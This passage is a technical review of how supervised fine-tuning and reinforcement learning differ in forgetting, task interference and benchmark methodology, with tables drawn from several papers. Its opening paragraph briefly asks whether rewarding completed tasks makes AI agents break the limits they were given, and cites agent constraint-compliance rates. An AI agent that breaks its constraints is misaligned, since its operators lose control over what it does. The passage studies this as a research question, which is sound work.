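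None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a single training stage. Two releases can differ in base model, data, rewards and built-in instructions at once, and the software around a model can matter as much as its training. The same model, GPT-5.4 Mini, met 60.1% of ANCHOR's constraints in OpenCode and 32.4% in Cline. To test whether rewarding completed tasks makes agents break limits, a developer would have to run the same impossible tasks in the same software on checkpoints from immediately before and after that training.

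## Separating the method from its data and settings

In controlled comparisons, reinforcement learning usually preserves a model's other abilities better than SFT does. This seems to be mainly because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own current responses. But the size of the advantage depends on where the SFT examples come from, on the learning rate and sometimes on bugs in the training software, so an apparent difference between methods can be due to these factors instead.

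### Three ways to train on one task

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues trained four finished assistants from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one task at a time. The tasks were IFEval-style constraints, MMLU questions and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. They compared three methods:

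- SFT on correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct
- Self-SFT, which uses correct responses that the model itself wrote before training
- GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise

They then measured how much accuracy the model had gained on the target task and how much it had lost, on average, on the other tasks, which also included competition maths and two safety tests. In each cell below, the first number is the gain and the second is the loss, both in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

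| Model | Method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT taught the constraints better than GRPO did, by about seven points in both models, but caused far larger losses elsewhere. The models in the IFEval columns therefore learned different amounts, and SFT's larger gain may explain some of its larger loss. That explanation doesn't work for Countdown, where GRPO gained much more than SFT and lost nothing.

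Self-SFT also forgot much more than GRPO when the two gained about the same amount. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for Self-SFT from 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup>, the model forgot less but never reached the same target accuracy, even after ten passes through the data instead of two. They tested only those two rates here. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the table trained at an even lower rate, 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, and Llama still lost up to 38.5 points with SFT, so a high learning rate cannot be the whole explanation.

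GRPO differs from SFT in three ways that could protect other abilities: it usually includes a KL penalty, weights responses by their advantage, and trains on responses that the current model has just written. Chen and colleagues removed the first two in turn. Without the KL penalty, the balance of gain and loss was similar in every case except the Llama models trained on IFEval. Because IFEval training targets instruction following, a developer who trains a Llama model on constraints has reason to test the penalty before dropping it.

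To remove the advantage weighting, they used REINFORCE, an older algorithm that simply reinforces rewarded responses. It produced smaller gains than GRPO on the trained task in most cases, and training on MMLU and Countdown caused no forgetting. But training on IFEval lowered Llama's scores on other tasks by 7.7 points, more than twice the drop with GRPO.

That leaves the model's own current responses as the most likely cause. Chen and colleagues found support for this when they ran SFT on new responses that the model generated at the start of each epoch. With IFEval and MMLU as target tasks, two Qwen models trained this way matched or beat ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. Developers can therefore get much of the benefit without reinforcement learning by regenerating and filtering the training responses every epoch.

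GRPO's small losses in task performance may partly reflect gentle training. Llama's AlpacaEval score rose from 41.6 to 43.1 after GRPO on constraints, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues' constraint training cut Tülu 3's score by more than a third. Constraint training also damaged maths performance in the base models that Wei and colleagues tested, even though those models were trained on their own responses.

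### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Theory might lead one to expect the opposite result. As mentioned earlier, the two methods minimise the KL divergence between the ideal model $\pi^*$ and the trained model $\pi_\theta$ in opposite directions, forward for SFT and reverse for reinforcement learning:

$$\mathrm{KL}[\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right].$$

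The forward divergence is large when the ideal model often gives a response that the trained model almost never gives. Minimising it pushes the trained model to cover all of the ideal model's responses. The reverse divergence is large when the trained model gives responses that the ideal model would not. A model can keep it low by giving only one of the ideal model's responses, so minimising it seems likely to cause forgetting.

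Chen and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a simulation in which each response is a number. The ideal distribution has two peaks, an old one at −3 representing existing abilities and a new one at 3.5 representing the target task. Training aims only at the new peak. They measure forgetting as the loss of overlap with the old peak, on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the model starts with a single peak near the old task, it has to move that peak to learn the new one. By the time it has done so, it has lost 0.64 with the forward divergence, which corresponds to SFT, and 0.70 with the reverse, so SFT forgets slightly less in this case. But if the model starts with two peaks, one near the old task and a smaller one at 0.5, training with the reverse divergence moves the smaller peak to 3.5 and barely changes the other. Training with the forward divergence first stretches the smaller peak, then moves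 probability from the old peak to cover the target, and the model loses 0.12.

An assistant that already follows some constraints probably resembles the model with two peaks. When Chen and colleagues moved the new target further from the smaller peak, training with the reverse divergence caused forgetting too. This suggests that reinforcement learning protects less against forgetting when the model hardly ever shows the desired behaviour.

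A difference in learning rates weakens the simulation's two-peak comparison. The forward divergence succeeded only at a learning rate of 0.15. At 0.01, the rate used for the reverse divergence, it did not learn the new task. Chen and colleagues tried no rates in between, so the figure of 0.12 may be due as much to the learning rate as to the direction of the divergence.

### Distance from the starting model

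Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer a more general explanation in *RL's Razor*. They argue that a model forgets in proportion to how far training moves it, and that reinforcement learning finds solutions close to the starting model.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and measured forgetting on six benchmarks, including IFEval. They trained dozens of models with different settings, rather than choosing one setting per method, and compared the best retention each method achieved at each level of performance on the new task. Their grid allowed 80 combinations of settings for SFT and 10 for GRPO, so SFT had more chances to do well. GRPO still kept the old benchmark scores nearly unchanged as the model learned the new task, while SFT lowered them on all three tasks. Repeating the SFT runs on the chemistry questions with 7- and 14-billion-parameter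 models did not improve the trade-off between learning the new task and keeping the old scores.

However, the SFT responses came from DeepSeek-R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry, and both write very differently from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The experiment therefore compares reinforcement learning with the most disruptive form of SFT, in which a model learns to imitate responses unlike its own.

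The pens and notebooks example shows why reinforcement learning should stay close to the starting model. Suppose that model gives a right answer with working 40% of the time, a bare right answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 50% of the time. Reinforcement learning that only removes the wrong answers leaves 80% with working and 20% bare. SFT on bare right answers leaves 100% bare. Both new models are always right, but the first diverges from the starting model by ln 2, or 0.69, and the second by ln 10, or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that removing the wrong answers and keeping the right ones in their original proportions gives the smallest possible divergence for a model that is always right. They also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest always-correct model it can represent. Neural networks do not generally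 meet those conditions, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge, so the result explains a tendency but does not guarantee it.

The strongest evidence that distance predicts forgetting comes from a small experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a simple network to respond to each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so many different labellings were correct. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_0\,\|\,\pi]$ of the starting model from the trained one, measured on this new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on a separate task of recognising clothes. Changes in the weights explained 34% to 58%. SFT on the correct labelling closest to the starting model caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which is the best evidence that the choice of examples matters more than the algorithm.

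In language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The 96% cited in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is for the digit classifier. Chen and colleagues found a still weaker relation, a correlation of 0.52, or about 27% of the variation. They pooled tasks on which the divergence differs by a factor of ten or more, which probably lowers the correlation. For their two smallest models, GRPO always had the smallest divergence and forgot the least, but in four of the six comparisons between the two kinds of SFT, the version with the larger divergence forgot less. The divergence is therefore a useful warning sign of forgetting, but too rough to rank two similar SFT runs.

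### Interference between tasks

A developer who trains several abilities in turn also needs to know whether learning a new one will undo an earlier one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four tasks, either one after another or all mixed together. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Code |
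| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| SFT, one task after another | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| SFT, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| GRPO, one task after another | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |
| GRPO, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |

SFT in stages left the model worse at everything than before, while GRPO in stages gave the best results of all. SFT on the mixed data improved all four tasks, so the collapse comes from combining SFT with separate stages rather than from either alone.

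Zhu, Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's advantages, which add up to zero within a group, so any change that would make all the responses more likely cancels out. Imagine a model with three weights, where the first affects every response, the second only maths and the third only code. Suppose that making each of two maths responses more likely would change the weights by (5, 1, 0) and (5, −1, 0), and each of two code responses by (5, 0, 1) and (5, 0, −1). SFT on the first response of each pair gives updates of (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1), which point in nearly the same direction. GRPO with advantages of +1 and −1 gives averaged updates of (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which change different weights.

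The measured updates are consistent with this. For GRPO, the average similarity between the updates for different tasks was about 0.00001 on a scale from −1 to 1, no more than would be expected of unrelated directions in a space of a billion dimensions. For SFT, it was 0.1 or more. But similar updates do not necessarily conflict, since two tasks that change the weights in similar ways may help each other. GRPO training on maths also raised the science score by 7.6 points, so updates that look unrelated in the weights can still have large effects on other tasks.

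The paper also points to sparsity as a possible explanation, since GRPO noticeably changed only about 20% of the weights, compared with 93% under SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues had already found that updates are sparse because training usually stores weights in a 16-bit format that rounds away very small changes. When they trained in 32-bit precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same, so sparsity probably doesn't protect the other tasks.

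In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained separate Llama-3.1-8B models on five tasks, including instruction following, and merged them in pairs to test interference. With TIES, a merging method that discards minor and conflicting weight changes, the SFT model's instruction-following score fell from 63.9 to 47.5 on average, while the GRPO model's stayed at 90.0. Logic puzzle scores fell under both methods, by 58% for SFT and 24% for GRPO in relative terms. GRPO's advantage in instruction following also appeared with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. These results may help explain why task arithmetic worked so well for the specialists described earlier, which were all trained with reinforcement learning.

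The first of their three reasons is again that the model trains on its own responses, which leads to smaller updates. The total change in the maths model's weights was 6.5 with SFT, 2.36 with SFT on the model's own correct responses and 0.78 with reinforcement learning.

The second is that reinforcement learning makes smaller updates as the model nears a perfect success rate. For a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of $p$, the average size of the advantage, before any rescaling, cannot exceed $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That limit is 0.5 when half the responses pass and about 0.1 when 99% do. SFT keeps training the model to match its examples however well the model already performs. This protection depends on the pipeline, because a developer who keeps replacing solved prompts with harder ones also keeps the updates large.

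The third reason, learning from failures as well as successes, is a doubtful explanation of forgetting. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that a version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong responses retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO, which learns from wrong responses that another model wrote, behaved like SFT.

### Disputed SFT baselines

Several recent papers argue that researchers have compared reinforcement learning with SFT done badly. Yu and colleagues survey many of these papers, which disagree about what went wrong.

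The learning rate may explain some of the loss of abilities after SFT. According to the survey, *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2026) found that smaller rates balance new and old abilities better. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain: SFT Forgets Far Less than You Think* (2026) reports the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where higher rates can bring larger gains but cause substantial losses elsewhere. It proposes choosing settings by a score that combines gains and losses. CapTrack's results for legal data, described earlier, are also consistent with this pattern.

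But *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) contains a clear counterexample. It trained Qwen3-14B-Base to reason at two rates.

| Learning rate | Passes through the data | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0 | 14.7 | 64.2 |
| 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 1 | 44.3 | 54.3 |
| 1 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 1 | 28.7 | 40.5 |
| 1 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 2 | 39.0 | 41.6 |

The lower rate was worse on both benchmarks, and on IFEval by almost 14 points after one pass. Yu and colleagues describe another finding from the paper that may explain this. Performance on unfamiliar tasks first falls and then recovers as SFT continues, so a slow run could spend longer in the dip. If so, the dip lasted a long time, because a second pass at the lower rate raised IFEval by only one point, though it raised AIME by ten. The starting model may also matter, since this was a base model, while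 CapTrack fine-tuned finished assistants. The survey also cites a 2025 paper by Jin and colleagues in which performance improved first and declined later. A comparison at a single stopping point can therefore favour either method by accident.

The training data is another possible cause. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of SFT's apparent failure to training prompts that all use the same template, so that the model learns habits tied to that template and does not adapt when the instructions change. When the training data included varied prompts and chains of thought to imitate, SFT matched or beat their reinforcement learning baselines. They used puzzles such as Sokoban and arithmetic with playing cards to test whether models can handle new instructions and harder problems. Whether models keep their earlier abilities is a separate question.

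Still, one detail in Chen and colleagues' results fits the idea. They used one fixed prompt template for Countdown and another for MMLU, while the IFEval prompts varied. For both models in the table above, SFT did the least damage when the training data was IFEval. After SFT on Countdown, the same two models' AlpacaEval scores fell from 41.6 and 36.5 to 0.0 and 0.4. The models seem more likely to have started answering everything as if it were a number puzzle than to have lost their knowledge. GRPO used the same templates without this effect, so fixed prompts are at most part of the cause.

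The third possible cause is software. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports two bugs in widely used open-source training frameworks. To save memory, SFT often processes a batch in several pieces and adds up their gradients before updating the model. Because of a bug introduced in DeepSpeed in September 2024, the optimiser received only the first piece's gradients when it ran on the computer's main processor, so if a batch was split into eight equal pieces, seven of them had no effect on the update.

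The second bug, in OpenRLHF and some other frameworks, averages the loss incorrectly. Suppose one piece has 100 response tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 1,900 with an average of 1.0. The correct average over all tokens is 1.05, but the buggy code averaged the two averages and got 1.5. Each token in the short piece therefore counted 19 times as much as one in the long piece. In data that mixes brief answers with long reasoning, an error like this could unintentionally shift the balance between the two abilities.

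Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the bugs fixed one at a time, running each version three times. The average SFT score over six benchmarks rose from 48.3 to 54.0, and the DeepSpeed fix accounted for most of the gain. MMLU-Pro, which is not part of the maths training, rose from 43.8 to 49.8. The bugs could therefore make SFT look worse both at learning new abilities and at preserving others.

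The corrected SFT followed by GRPO reached 57.0 on maths, ahead of every published method in the comparison that blends the two kinds of training. The best of those, SRFT, had reported 53.2. SRFT's own SFT baseline used a tenth of the learning rate used in other studies, along with other changed settings, which together lowered its score by 5.5 points. Setting the learning rate too high therefore makes SFT appear to cause forgetting, while setting it too low makes SFT appear unable to learn.

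Earlier papers gave Llama-3.1-8B a simplified prompt because the model supposedly could not follow the full one. After correctly implemented SFT, it followed the full prompt without trouble, so the apparent limitation was probably due to poor training.

These corrections weaken claims that SFT learns poorly. They are weaker evidence against the claim that SFT forgets more than reinforcement learning, because Limozin and colleagues did not compare forgetting under the two methods. SRFT still reports a higher average than the corrected pipeline on science and general knowledge (62.5 against 59.9), which the survey's summary omits.

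### A procedure for comparing methods

A comparison that can tell the method apart from its circumstances needs the following steps:

1. Start every method from the same checkpoint and give it the same prompts.
2. Tune the settings of each method separately, on problems kept apart from the final test.
3. Save checkpoints throughout training, and compare methods where they have gained equally on the target.
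4. Use the same token limit for every model, and report how many responses reach it.
5. Repeat each final configuration with at least three random seeds.
6. Test on types of constraint that no method trained on.
7. Score every response for both correctness and compliance, and report joint success.

The first step is difficult because Self-SFT drops every prompt the model never solves, while GRPO keeps them and may learn from them later. Researchers should report how many prompts contributed to each run.

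Tuning each method separately matters because the same learning rate produces very different changes under different losses. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows one way to guard against a weak baseline. It trains a competing method, SDFT, at five or six learning rates for each combination of model and dataset, and compares all of these runs with a single run of its own method. If SDFT performs worse at every rate, a poorly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the gap.

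Comparing methods at equal gain can change the conclusion considerably. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, SFT raised Llama's IFEval score by 25.2 points but lost 27.8 elsewhere, while GRPO gained 18.4 and lost 3.4. A hypothetical earlier SFT checkpoint that gained 18 points and lost 6 would reduce the difference in losses from more than 24 points to less than 3. Saving such a checkpoint takes almost no extra effort. The comparison should also report the computing time.

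An equal token limit is necessary but may still be unfair to models that write long responses. The 8,192-token limit used for SustainScore probably cut off some long chains of thought, and *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* allows only 1,280 tokens for IFEval, which is plenty for a direct answer but not for a model that reasons first. If a model would solve 80% of the problems but the limit cuts off 30% of its responses at random, it scores 56% and appears worse than a model that solves 60% with short responses. Rerunning the cut-off responses with twice the limit shows whether the limit lowered the score.

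The random seed affects scores on individual benchmarks more than it affects averages. In the SFT runs by Limozin and colleagues, the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.2 points on the maths average but 1.4 on AIME 2024 and 2.9 on GPQA. A three-point difference between two runs on one benchmark could easily come from the seed.

The test needs types of constraint that were absent from training, and splitting one dataset does not provide them. Chen and colleagues divided one collection of constrained prompts into 13,000 for training and 1,972 for testing, so the test prompts were new, but their types of constraint had probably appeared in training. SFT's seven-point lead on the target task might shrink or disappear on unseen constraints such as those in IFBench.

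Measuring joint success reveals losses that separate averages can hide. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning raised correctness from 40.6% to 65.0% on maths prompts that also set a format, but the model then failed to follow the format. Correctness alone would have made the training look successful. Joint success can also be lower than high averages on both measures suggest. When Qi and colleagues varied the number of constraints, models satisfied over 94% of them on average and had an average SustainScore of 84%. If a prompt had five constraints and each was met independently 94% of the time, only 73% of responses would meet all five. Joint success on the problems the model had originally solved could then be anywhere from 57% to 73%.

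### Sampling error on MathIF

Even a well-designed comparison can mistake noise for an effect if the test is small. MathIF has 420 prompts, and Fu and colleagues sampled the responses at random, so a second test of the same model would give a slightly different score. If the responses before and after training are independent, the standard error of the difference between two compliance rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

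$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{420}}.$$

SFT lowered compliance in Qwen2.5-7B from 15.95% to 7.86%. The standard error is 2.2 points, so this fall is about 3.6 standard errors, which chance alone would produce about once in 3,000 comparisons. Fu and colleagues report 16 comparisons between a trained model and its base, so a difference this large would rarely appear by chance in any of them.

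In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compliance fell from 9.76% to 8.09%. This fall of 1.7 points is smaller than its standard error of 2.0 points, so a difference of this size is quite likely even if training changed nothing. The test would need about 2,300 prompts for a 1.7-point fall to be two standard errors from zero.

Assuming that the results are independent can make the standard error too large or too small. Both models answered the same 420 prompts, and if they tend to comply on the same ones, comparing them prompt by prompt gives a smaller standard error. But many prompts share the same constraints. The 140 prompts with three constraints use only 15 different triples, so a model that cannot manage one triple fails on about nine prompts. If this reduced the 420 prompts to the equivalent of 105 independent ones, the standard error would double, and the fall in Qwen2.5-7B would be only 1.8 standard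 errors. A researcher with the individual responses can estimate the standard error more accurately by resampling whole sets of constraints instead of single prompts.

None of these calculations covers variation between training runs. Fu and colleagues report one score for each combination of model and method, so the difference of 3.6 standard errors shows only that this particular fine-tuned model complies less than its base. Testing whether SFT on the same data would lower compliance again would require repeating the training with different random seeds.
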